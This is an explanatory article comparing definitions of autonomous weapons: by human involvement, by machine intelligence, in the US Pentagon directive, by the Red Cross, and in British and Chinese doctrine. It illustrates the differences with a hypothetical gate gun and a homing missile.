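# Defining Autonomous Weapons by Human Input or by Machine Intelligence

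## Two things people mean by an autonomous weapon

For most experts and policymakers today, a weapon system is autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself after someone has activated it, with no more human involvement. Selecting and engaging a target means determining which target to attack and then attacking it. States have discussed such weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose parties meet in Geneva, and much of the difficulty has been over the word "autonomous". Some people use it to mean that no human has to act before the weapon uses force, while others mean that the machine's decision-making is sophisticated. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016) found that the states which spoke at the first three CCW expert meetings understood the word quite differently. Some of their definitions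 covered weapons already in service, while others applied only to weapons that nobody had yet built.

A tripwire mine and a chess program show how much the two meanings differ. Once someone has strung the wire, armed the charge and left, the mine can kill without any further human act, and it detects only a pull on the wire. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, also acts without help once a game is under way. But it chooses its moves in a game with between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ possible positions, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The mine is about as autonomous as a weapon can be when judged by human involvement, but it hardly qualifies when judged by sophistication. Deep Blue would be a better candidate by that second standard if it were a weapon.

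### Scharre's three dimensions

In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (2015), Paul Scharre, who had worked on the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, attributed the confusion to people using "autonomy" for three different ideas: the command-and-control relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of task the machine takes over. A system's place on one of these dimensions does not determine its place on the others. Scharre offered them as a replacement for the "levels of autonomy" that officials and engineers kept drawing up, which were rarely consistent with one another.

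People often describe the human-machine relationship in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the machine does part of the job, then waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human on the loop, the machine does not wait, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. These arrangements are more formally called "semi-autonomous", "human-supervised autonomous" and "fully autonomous", and which one applies does not depend on how intelligent the machine is.

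Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, is usually cited for the use of these phrases to classify weapons. The organisation did not coin them. It presented the division as one that people often made already, and it quoted a 2009 US Air Force plan that foresaw humans moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop". It added that a weapon counts as fully autonomous if its human supervisor has so little scope to supervise that he might as well be absent. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer whom Human Rights Watch cites and who favours such weapons, agreed that an operator who merely rubber-stamps an engagement provides no effective oversight. The later demand for "meaningful human control", meaning involvement that is informed and effective and not just present, reflects the same idea.

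Two people can both define autonomous weapons by human involvement and still disagree about which weapons qualify. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) pointed out that the Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop. The organisation's own term, "fully autonomous weapon", excludes weapons with real human supervision.

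Human involvement also takes different forms, which Matt Scherer's *Who's to Blame (Part 2)* (2016) divides into direction, monitoring and control. Direction is everything people decide about a weapon's operation, from its design and programming to orders about target and timing. Monitoring is watching what the weapon does, and control is being able to change or stop it in real time. Strong direction can make up for weak control. Nobody can recall a fire-and-forget missile after launch, but if a person has set the target, timing and method of attack, Scherer sees it as the kind of weapon militaries have had for decades. A tripwire mine can't be recalled either, and it has much less direction because the person who chose its location didn't choose its victim.

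The last consideration is the task, which Scharre illustrates by comparing a mine with a toaster. Both work by a very simple mechanical switch and have humans out of the loop once someone has started them, but only the mine endangers passers-by. A self-driving car steers and changes lanes by itself while the passenger chooses the destination, so it is autonomous for some tasks and not for others. Scharre concludes that calling a whole machine autonomous without naming the task is meaningless.

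Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, list many such tasks in weapons: acquiring, tracking and identifying targets, aiming, choosing which targets to hit and in what order, timing the shot, homing in, and detonating. Machines have long done several of these without much controversy. The dispute is over choosing and attacking particular targets, which the International Committee of the Red Cross calls the "critical functions".

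### Intelligence as a way of deciding

The other measure is the machine's intelligence. On this view, a system is more autonomous the better it can work out what to do from its inputs and the algorithms its designers gave it. CNAS measures a system's intelligence by its "ability to determine the best course of action" towards its goals across many settings. Boulanin similarly describes the technical approach to autonomy in terms of how far a system can govern its own behaviour and deal with uncertainty in its environment. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, defines autonomy as machines performing tasks that normally require human intelligence.

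In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, a 2017 paper for the London institute Chatham House, M. L. Cummings gives almost exactly that last formula as a general definition of artificial intelligence. She was not very happy with it, since a house thermostat arguably meets it by perceiving the temperature and adjusting it. More important here, none of these definitions mentions a person who might approve the machine's choice or stop it.

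Boulanin breaks any autonomous function into sensing, deciding and acting. Sensors collect data that software interprets, a control system picks an action, and motors or guns carry it out. The simplest control system is a set of if-then rules. His example is a landmine that detonates if the weight on it is between X and Y kilograms. A control system that decides slightly better also stores a model of the world, such as the floor plan in a robot vacuum cleaner, but it still uses fixed rules to go straight from situation to action.

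An optimising control system, by contrast, compares the likely consequences of several actions and takes the one that best serves its goal. Boulanin's example is an air-to-air missile that works out the quickest and most energy-efficient route to its target. Somebody else has already picked the target, so the missile is fairly sophisticated but does not choose whom to attack.

A system doesn't need a complicated way of deciding to make good decisions. In 2007 researchers "solved" checkers by calculating the best move for every relevant position, roughly 10¹⁴ of them. A program that only looked up its next move in a table of those results would be a huge set of if-then rules, but it would never choose badly. The CNAS definition handles this case by requiring good decisions in many different settings, since the table works only for checkers. A system can also be sophisticated without learning.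 Libratus, which defeated top human poker players in 2017, used computational game theory and, according to CNAS, no machine learning.

### Automatic, automated, autonomous

People who measure autonomy by sophistication usually sort machines into three levels. "Automatic" systems, such as tripwires, mines, toasters, and old thermostats, respond to their surroundings in a simple, mechanical way. "Automated" systems, such as programmable thermostats, follow more complex rules. "Autonomous" systems are only those that direct themselves, learn, or behave in ways that nobody could have predicted from reading the code. Scharre's examples are a robot that taught itself to walk and the Nest thermostat, which learns. He reports this usage without much enthusiasm and warns that the levels have no clear boundaries.

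Cummings tried to draw a line between automated and autonomous systems. In her account, an automated system follows clear if-then-else rules deterministically, so the same input always produces the same output unless something breaks. An autonomous system reasons probabilistically. It makes a best guess from its sensor data and may respond differently to the same input on two occasions. One of her main examples is the driverless car, which has to estimate where every nearby vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian will be in the next few seconds.

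Scharre lists self-driving cars under "automated". The cruise missile presents the reverse problem. Brookings' *The evolution of artificial intelligence and future of national security* says the computers that guide one follow an elaborate but predetermined script, and concludes, "This is autonomy. It is not AI." By Cummings's test, a system that follows a predetermined script is not autonomous. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Human Rights Watch quotes, instead distinguishes automatic from autonomous robots by their surroundings. An automatic robot runs through programmed moves in a structured place, like an arm painting a car. An autonomous robot also follows a program, but it adjusts to sensor data in open and unstructured places.

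Cummings's test is the sharpest of these, but it ties probabilistic reasoning to unpredictable behavior, and a machine can have either without the other. A program can calculate with probabilities and still give the same answer to the same input every time, as a trained image classifier normally does. Conversely, Boulanin mentions a simple vacuum cleaner that turns left or right at random when it meets an obstacle, which makes it harder to predict but no more intelligent.

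The part of the distinction that survives concerns uncertainty, which Cummings develops with a scale of human reasoning adapted from Jens Rasmussen's work. A pilot uses skill to keep the aircraft level, and follows rules when a fire light comes on and the manual gives the procedure. The captain who landed his airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 had no rule that fitted, and had to imagine quickly how each option would turn out. If-then programming handles skills and rules well if the sensors are good, but the machine has to guess when it is unclear which rule applies. Cummings thought in 2017 that computers could not yet replicate the captain's kind of reasoning, but her distinction does not depend on that judgement about the machines of the time.

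Arguments that are supposed to rest on the human's role sometimes also depend on how sophisticated the machine is. Human Rights Watch defines its target by human involvement, yet it exempts certain missile defences partly because they are "automatic", running a programmed sequence in a structured environment. Scharre, in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, agrees with the general practice of leaving mines out of discussions of autonomous weapons, although no person is in the loop when a mine goes off. His reasons are that people know where they put the mine and that such a simple device is predictable. These may be good reasons for treating such weapons more leniently, but simplicity and predictability are properties of the machine, so they would be irrelevant to a definition based only on human involvement.

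### One gun, four versions

An invented example shows how each measure can move while the other stays put. Suppose a gun covers a gate, and in front of the gate there is a pressure plate. The plate reports a weight *w* in kilograms. The gun's computer has a single rule, which is to treat anything of 50 kilograms or more as a target. When that happens a light comes on in the guardroom, and the gun fires only if the guard presses a button. Writing *h* = 1 for "the guard has pressed it", the complete decision rule is:

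fire if *w* ≥ 50 and *h* = 1

An 80-kilogram intruder turns the light on, and so does a 60-kilogram deer. The guard looks out of the window and, if it is the deer, leaves the button alone. This is a weapon with a human in the loop and very little intelligence. Now an engineer disconnects the button:

fire if *w* ≥ 50

The sensor and threshold are the same. The machine is no more capable, and it still ranks near the bottom of the ladder of machine intelligence, with tripwires. But the human has gone from in the loop to out of it, so the gun now shoots any deer or postman that sets off the sensor.

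There is a version in between, in which the gun waits ten seconds after the plate registers a target and then fires unless the guard presses a stop button. That puts him on the loop. Cut the ten seconds to half a second and the circuit diagram stays the same, but the guard can hardly judge anything in that time. (Half a second is the figure that the military-robotics writer P. W. Singer gives, in a passage Human Rights Watch quotes, for overriding certain air-defence guns.)

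Next, put the button back and replace the threshold with a learned classifier. The engineers add a camera, collect thousands of recordings, label each one "armed intruder" or "something else", and train a program to pick up the patterns that separate the two. The reason for going to this trouble is that some distinctions are very hard to write down as rules. The CNAS illustration is telling an apple from a tomato, when both are round, red and shiny with a green stem: a child can do it, and a program can learn it from enough labelled pictures, but hardly anyone could spell out how. The trained classifier takes a new recording *x* and returns a score *p*(*x*) between 0 and 1, its estimate that the recording shows an armed intruder. The rule becomes:

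fire if *p*(*x*) ≥ 0.95 and *h* = 1

Suppose the deer scores 0.01, the postman 0.10 and the intruder 0.97. The machine still applies a threshold, but now to an estimate that the program learned to make rather than to a raw reading from the plate. By the probabilistic half of Cummings's test, the machine has gone from automated to autonomous. The guard's role is unchanged, since he still has to press the button before anything happens. Disconnecting the button a second time gives the fourth version.

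| | Guard must press the button | No button |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight threshold** | Human in the loop, simple machine. The deer turns on the light and the guard spares it. | Human out of the loop, simple machine. The gun shoots the deer. |
| **Learned classifier** | Human in the loop, sophisticated machine. The light stays off for the deer. | Human out of the loop, sophisticated machine. The gun ignores the deer and shoots whatever scores 0.95 or more. |

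Moving along a row changes only the human's part, and moving down a column changes only the machine's. The two measures give the most different results for the top right and bottom left corners. The crude gun without a button selects and engages targets by itself, so it is an autonomous weapon under a literal reading of the usual definition, while the far more capable gun with a button is not. Scharre made both points to the delegates in Geneva in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), saying that a very intelligent system can still keep a human in or on the loop and that an autonomous weapon "need not be very intelligent".

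The pressure plate's one way of going wrong, which the engineer can state in advance, is that it cannot tell heavy things apart. The classifier in the lower row makes fewer mistakes if its training went well, but they can be stranger, so the lower row is not simply the safer one. Boulanin describes an experiment in which image-recognition software labeled a lion as a library after a change to the picture too slight for the human eye to notice. With the button connected, a guard looking out of the window has some chance of catching an error like that.

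The two measures are independent as definitions, but people behave differently around a machine they have come to trust. Human Rights Watch cites the philosopher Peter Asaro on "automation bias", the tendency to go on trusting an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. A guard whose light comes on for every deer will probably check each time. If the light comes on only when the classifier is nearly certain, and the classifier has been right all year, he may well press the button without getting up to look.

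## The United States directive and the Red Cross definition

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon closely follows the one the Pentagon adopted in November 2012 in Directive 3000.09, which binds only the US armed forces. A 2017 amendment only updated official titles and references, and the first major revision came in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the 2012 version, commented on the revision in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

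The current edition of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The earlier edition (2012) said "a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", but the change makes little difference, since both glossaries define an operator as a person.

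The definition doesn't mention artificial intelligence or how well the weapon decides. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) cites a Pentagon official who said that not every autonomous weapon system would use AI. A weapon's sophistication affects what its developers must do, but not whether the weapon is autonomous. If a system uses AI, for instance, they must test that they can quickly reprogram it on new data.

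### Reading the definition clause by clause

The glossary does not define "activated". In practice, the words "once activated" and "further" mean that only what people do after switching the weapon on counts as human input. If the weapon needs nothing more from anyone after that, it is autonomous, even if officers spent a week planning the attack.

This puts very different situations in the same class. A sailor who arms a gun for twenty seconds against an incoming missile knows almost exactly what the gun will shoot at. A loitering munition flies over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. If it stays up for six hours, the person who launched it knows less and less about what is underneath. Outside the definition, the directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe that matches the operator's intentions, and otherwise to break off or get more operator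 input. The 2023 edition adds a geographic area to the timeframe.

Because the definition uses the word "can", a weapon that is able to pick its own targets is autonomous even if a person usually picks them. The entry for semi-autonomous weapons depends instead on intent. Such a weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. So a weapon that can pick its own targets, but whose owners intend never to let it, seems to fit both entries. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), some weapons that can now operate fully autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous ones "by doctrine and policy alone". A change of orders could quickly move such a weapon from one class to the other.

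The 2012 directive defined target selection as the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged", which sounds like a decision. The 2023 glossary defines it as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". The new wording is harder to apply, because a semi-autonomous weapon may also identify potential targets. The distinction is presumably between finding possible targets and choosing which to attack. The glossary does not define "engage", but the directive covers lethal, non-lethal and even non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, so a weapon can be autonomous in the Pentagon's sense without being able to kill anyone.

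A weapon satisfies the last clause, "without further intervention by an operator", if it needs no further action by a person, even if a person could intervene. The class therefore includes weapons with a human on the loop, as the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that wanted a broad ban, also observed in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

In the earlier example, the gun at the gate is semi-autonomous as long as the guard has to press a button before each shot, and it becomes autonomous when the engineer disconnects the button. The version that waits ten seconds for the guard to press a stop button is an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", which the directive treats as a kind of autonomous weapon. A supervised weapon must let the operator step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The version with a half-second delay would probably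 fail that test, although it has the same stop button.

### One missile in two classes

Homing missiles are the hardest weapons to classify, and their class depends largely on how the phrase "specific target group" is read. In a hypothetical case, a patrol aircraft reports four enemy warships 150 kilometres away, sailing together at 54 kilometres an hour. A commander immediately launches a missile at them. It flies at 900 kilometres an hour, so it takes ten minutes to arrive, and nobody can contact it during the flight. Near the end it switches on its seeker, a small radar in the nose, and homes in on one of the four ships, although nobody has specified which one.

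This missile is semi-autonomous because the commander has selected the flotilla, and the Department of Defense gives a particular flotilla of enemy vessels as an example of a specific target group. The missile identifies the individual ship, so under the glossary entry on target selection alone, it would seem to select a target too. But under the entry on semi-autonomous weapons, the commander's choice of the group is enough to make the missile semi-autonomous.

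Now suppose the commander has no report of particular ships and knows only that enemy frigates of a certain model use a certain strait. He sends the same missile there to hit whichever one it finds. Under the 2023 glossary, these frigates are not a specific target group, because a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, doesn't count as one. The missile is therefore an autonomous weapon when he uses it this way, although its seeker, software and warhead are unchanged. The 2012 edition used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it, which left more room to argue that "the frigates in the strait" were one.

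The age of the aircraft's report also matters. During the ten-minute flight the ships can sail 9 kilometres in any direction, so they must be within a circle of about 250 square kilometres. If the report was already two hours old at launch, they could be up to 117 kilometres from where the aircraft saw them, and the circle grows to about 43,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Denmark. The missile could hardly search all of that, and wherever it searched, it would be more likely to find a ship that the commander never had in mind.

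The directive covers such cases by classing a missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker comes on. It sets no minimum for that probability. "Maximize" is also a strange standard, since the best procedure available for a two-hour-old report may still be a poor one. The human input in this case is largely good information and careful timing, which an inspector could not detect by taking the missile apart.

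A better seeker would not change the classification. One missile might head for the strongest radar echo, while another compares each ship with stored images and picks out the flagship. Both are semi-autonomous when the order is to hit the four ships and autonomous when it is to hit any frigate of a given model.

### What the classification triggers

The directive does not prohibit any class of weapon outright. It normally requires a senior review for autonomous weapons but not for semi-autonomous ones. In this review, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before it goes into service. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that the weapon will stay within its time and area limits, and that its way of choosing targets accounts for risks to people and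 things that are not targets. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

The directive exempts a supervised weapon from senior review if it defends a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks and selects only equipment, not people, as targets. The guard's gun would need a review even with a long delay before firing, because it shoots at intruders. If its owners aimed it at incoming rockets instead, it would probably be exempt. The directive also exempts weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

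In 2023 the Pentagon added an exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, which again may target only equipment. That restriction was not entirely new, because the older rule for defending bases and crewed vehicles already ruled out "selecting humans as targets". The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the exemption made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, the robot dog.

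The 2023 edition of the Department of Defense directive also drops the 2012 requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not start choosing its own targets if it loses communications. Instead, it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from review only if they have no mode in which their makers intend them to work autonomously. A drone designed to choose its own targets after the enemy jammed its radio would have such a mode, so it would still need a review. But the directive is now less explicit about lost communications, when the temptation to let the machine choose is strongest.

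The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 waiver clause made an exception for the legal review, which could not be waived. The current clause omits that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews.

### Human judgment and human control

Both editions require designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossaries define neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment". The directive does not explain why its drafters preferred "judgment" to "control", but its structure suggests a reason. The Department of Defense uses "control" for semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators must keep control over the decision to select targets. An autonomous weapon, by definition, can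 select targets without an operator. Requiring operator control over target selection in every weapon would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's procedure for approving autonomous ones.

People can exercise judgment before a weapon is launched. Before development begins, reviewers have to confirm that the weapon's design allows for human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes". A commander exercises judgment when she decides that a stretch of sea contains only warships, sets the missile's search area and limits its flight time, though she may have no control after that. This is close to Scherer's point that strong direction can make up for weak control, which is reasonable when the commander has good information but much less so when she doesn't know what the weapon will encounter. The word "appropriate" gives reviewers little guidance on how much she needs to know.

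This also means that the directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials sometimes give the impression that US policy does. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an April 2026 revision of the military's targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in response that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies do not select or strike targets autonomously. The second claim covers only AI technologies, so it could be true even if an air-defence gun that follows older programmed rules selects and fires at targets by itself.

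### The 2026 revision and the Anthropic dispute

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the secretary of war 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that, to keep up with the capabilities of AI systems, although the directive's definition of autonomous weapons doesn't mention AI. (The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.)

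In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth the same month, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid update might cut testing short or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. The 90 days ran out on 3 September. In October the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* still gave the 2023 wording as the American definition, so the 2023 edition is probably still in force.

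Autonomous weapons had also come up in the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In January Hegseth ordered companies selling AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk.

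On these accounts, the two sides disagreed about whether a supplier may restrict lawful uses of its product. The accounts do not establish that the dispute depended on the definition of an autonomous weapon. The definition might have mattered if the safeguards had stayed, because "fully autonomous" is not one of the directive's classes, and the parties could have argued over whether the phrase covered a supervised weapon that can fire by itself. The June memorandum addressed suppliers separately. Under it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), no company may, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that US forces depend on.

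### The Red Cross definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes international humanitarian law (IHL, the law of armed conflict), arrived at a similar definition. From 2014 it concentrated on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. By 2021 it was defining an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. A system that uses AI only to navigate or analyse intelligence does not necessarily qualify, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) notes.

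The Red Cross also describes how such a weapon works. Its sensors pick up features such as heat, shape, movement or speed, and the weapon compares them with a "target profile" that somebody has set in advance. If they match, it attacks. According to the Hindustan Times, the Red Cross concludes that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike.

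The Pentagon's definition depends on whether an operator has to do anything after activation, while the Red Cross's explanation also concerns what the user knows. The Red Cross definition covers even very simple machines, because a target profile can be as crude as a weight on a pressure plate. The two definitions classify most weapons the same way, but differ on a few. The classifications below follow from the two wordings and are not official rulings.

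| Weapon | Directive 3000.09 | Red Cross definition |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | Outside the directive's scope | Autonomous on a literal reading |
| Homing missile sent at four particular ships, free to hit any of them | Semi-autonomous | Arguably autonomous, since no person chose the ship |
| The same missile sent at any frigate of one model | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Air-defence gun that fires by itself while an operator can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Autonomous |
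| Jammer that picks which radars to jam | Autonomous | Doubtful, unless jamming counts as applying force |
| Drone whose pilot chooses each target | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous |

The disagreement over the missile is the most important of these, because the missile is an ordinary kind of weapon. Under the American definition, it is enough that a person has chosen the flotilla. The Red Cross's explanation refers to the specific target, and the person who launched the missile doesn't know which ship that will be. One could answer that the commander chose all four ships as the target. The Red Cross wording, unlike the 2023 directive, doesn't settle whether a group of ships can count as the target.

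On mines the directive simply stays out of the question. It does not apply to them, which is different from classifying them as non-autonomous.

### Whether the definitions are too broad

Critics often complain that both definitions cover too much. In *'A moral red line'?*, Rabechault and Zamora quote the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, who calls an anti-personnel mine autonomous "in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it". If a mine, a ship's missile defences and a drone that recognises tanks are all autonomous weapons, the term doesn't identify whatever is new about the drone. A ban on the whole class would also take away defences that navies have relied on for decades, and governments that own such defences would have good reason to reject it.

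The usual reply is that a definition only determines which weapons a set of rules covers, and the rules can then treat some of those weapons differently from others. The directive, for example, covers supervised missile defences but exempts many of them from senior review. The Red Cross also has a broad definition but wants to prohibit only two categories of autonomous weapons, according to the Lithuanian news report *Rusija ir Ukraina jau išbando, o JT ieško būdų apriboti* (tv3.lt). These are weapons that behave unpredictably and weapons designed or used to attack people directly. A missile defence system that fires only at incoming missiles would normally fall into neither category.

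The reply convincingly answers the fear of a sweeping ban, but it shifts some of the difficulty from the definition to the rules. A weapon's predictability depends partly on where people use it and partly on how it makes decisions. So a regulator who defines autonomous weapons purely by human input may still have to examine their algorithms to decide which weapons to prohibit.

Others think the American definition is too narrow. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system in its own right. Under the current directive, a program that only proposes targets for people to approve doesn't make a weapon autonomous, however much of the work it does. A wider definition would cover such programs but give up the fairly simple test of whether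 the weapon can select and engage a target without further human action.

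## British and Chinese definitions that set a higher bar

The Pentagon and the Red Cross classify a weapon mainly by whether a person still has to act before it attacks. For about a decade, the British armed forces also required that the machine be able to understand what its commanders wanted, which no machine could do. China's 2018 definition has more conditions and is almost as hard to meet.

### The British doctrine of 2011 and 2017

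The Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a doctrine note on drones, distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows predefined rules in response to sensor readings, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It uses that understanding and what it perceives to choose among several courses of action to bring about a desired state. It does not depend on human oversight, though a human may still oversee it. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

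"Higher-level intent" is a military idea. A sergeant ordered to keep the enemy from crossing a river tonight can choose to block the bridge, watch the ford or ask for artillery, and she will change her plan if the river floods. A gun that fires at every vehicle on the bridge may serve the same purpose, but it only follows a rule about vehicles on a bridge.

The ministry added a much more demanding explanation. Autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would need the same understanding of a situation as a human. Since nobody could build such a system, the ministry concluded that no unmanned aircraft in service or development was autonomous. It expected companies to market very complex rule-following systems as autonomous, but wanted the armed forces to keep calling them automated.

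The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) repeated both definitions almost unchanged and noted that they were tied to British policy and to the British reading of international law. The policy was that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". The ministry thought such weapons did not yet exist and might never exist.

### From the operator to the machine

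Two letters make the difference from the American definition easier to see. Let *H* mean that a weapon can select and attack a target without any further human act, and let *U* mean that it understands higher-level intent. Then, roughly:

Pentagon: autonomous if *H*

Ministry of Defence: autonomous if *H* and *U*

The British definition still requires that the weapon not depend on human oversight, which is a condition about the operator. But if *U* is false, the weapon is not autonomous whether *H* is true or false. In 2011 *U* was false for every machine in the world, so no machine met the definition, and nobody had to find out what the operator did.

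In 2011, the Ministry of Defence listed Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, and C-RAM, a land-based version, as "fully automated weapon systems". Both were in service at the time, and both have modes in which they fire without waiting for a person, who would be too slow. The Ministry also used "fully automated" for an unmanned aircraft that flies its whole mission without human intervention. A machine could therefore operate entirely by itself and still count as automated rather than autonomous.

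The gun at the gate would be automated in all four versions, with or without the guard's button. The learned classifier is a slightly awkward case, because nobody wrote its rules in advance, as the definition of an automated system requires. But it doesn't understand the base commander's intentions either. Under the 2011 explanation, a system that follows instructions without human-level understanding is only automated.

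The government's assurances also changed. In 2011 the ministry said it had no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention in the "weapon command and control chain", which is a promise about *H*. The 2017 promise was about "fully autonomous" weapons as the ministry defined them, and so about *H* and *U* together. A drone that hunted tanks by following fixed rules, with no one approving its shots, would seem to break the first promise but not the second. The ministry had already written in 2011 that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the system properly assessed the requirements of the law of armed conflict.

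In addition to its definition, the Ministry of Defence stated in 2017 that British weapons would always be under human control, whatever their classification. For defensive weapons with an automatic mode, however, it described human control as a person having set the mode's parameters. In Scherer's terms this is direction. It may be adequate for a gun that shoots only at incoming rockets, but it is a weaker guarantee than most readers would take from "always under human control".

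### The House of Lords objects

In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, a report mostly about civilian uses. The committee found the British military definition "clearly out of step" with those of other governments and wanted a new one within eight months, on the advice of military and AI experts. *Lords AI committee*, a commentary by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, highlights this criticism.

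One of the committee's reasons was diplomatic. If British delegates in Geneva meant something different by "autonomous weapon", they could contribute little to a discussion of how to regulate one and made it harder for others to agree on a definition. The other concerned Britain's own weapons. Peers feared an "ill-considered drift into increasingly autonomous weaponry", or, in a phrase that Army Technology quoted, "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory".

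The fear of drift is more serious, and it follows from the structure of the definition. Suppose the armed forces buy a gun that waits for approval, then a version that fires unless somebody stops it, and then a version that nobody can stop. Each purchase changes *H* a little and leaves *U* unchanged. The weapon never becomes autonomous in the British sense, so a policy against autonomous weapons never gives anyone a reason to reconsider. Other safeguards might, such as the legal review that every new British weapon has to pass.

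The government replied that it had no plans to change the definition, but four years later it withdrew the doctrine, the Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. According to a notice on the government's web page for the document, its replacement is the 2022 general air doctrine, *UK Air Power*.

### A country without a definition

By 2023, when a second Lords committee investigated AI in weapons, Britain had no working definition. In evidence quoted in UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, the ministry told the committee that an "overly narrow definition" could quickly become outdated and hold up international discussions. This worry was reasonable and very close to the first committee's complaint.

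The second committee's December 2023 report suggested two definitions, which the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) reprints. The definition of a "fully" autonomous weapon closely follows the Pentagon's, but adds that the weapon can also identify its targets and that the force is lethal. "Partially" autonomous weapons would have varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in functions such as identification, classification, interception and engagement. This second definition is much less useful because it is circular and sets no minimum level of autonomy, so a gunsight that labels vehicles for a human gunner might qualify.

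The government refused to adopt either definition, or any other, mainly because people in the international debate tend to treat an official definition as a first step toward a treaty banning whatever it describes. Ministers thought this would threaten British interests, especially while Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and that adversaries would use legal instruments to constrain Britain while ignoring them at home. They added that humanitarian law already prohibits the outcomes that worried the committee.

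Another objection was that the proposed definition of full autonomy depends on what a system *can* do, so it could cover a weapon whose owners never let it act autonomously. The word "can" causes the same difficulty in the American directive. This is a good argument for better wording, or for rules that distinguish between a capability and its use, but a much weaker one for having no definition. The government itself still had to use the term in the same response, when it agreed that people need proper training before they operate autonomous weapon systems and said that it opposed any such systems without meaningful human control.

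The government instead offered "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout a weapon's life, from design and testing to the settings chosen for a particular mission. A high-speed air defence system or an engagement at sea might justify more autonomy than a fight in a crowded city. One witness before the committee, in a transcript published by UK Parliament, found this promising but observed that nobody had yet worked out what it meant. The phrase moves British policy back towards the human's role, but it sets no threshold, so an official can't use it to judge whether a given weapon has too little human involvement.

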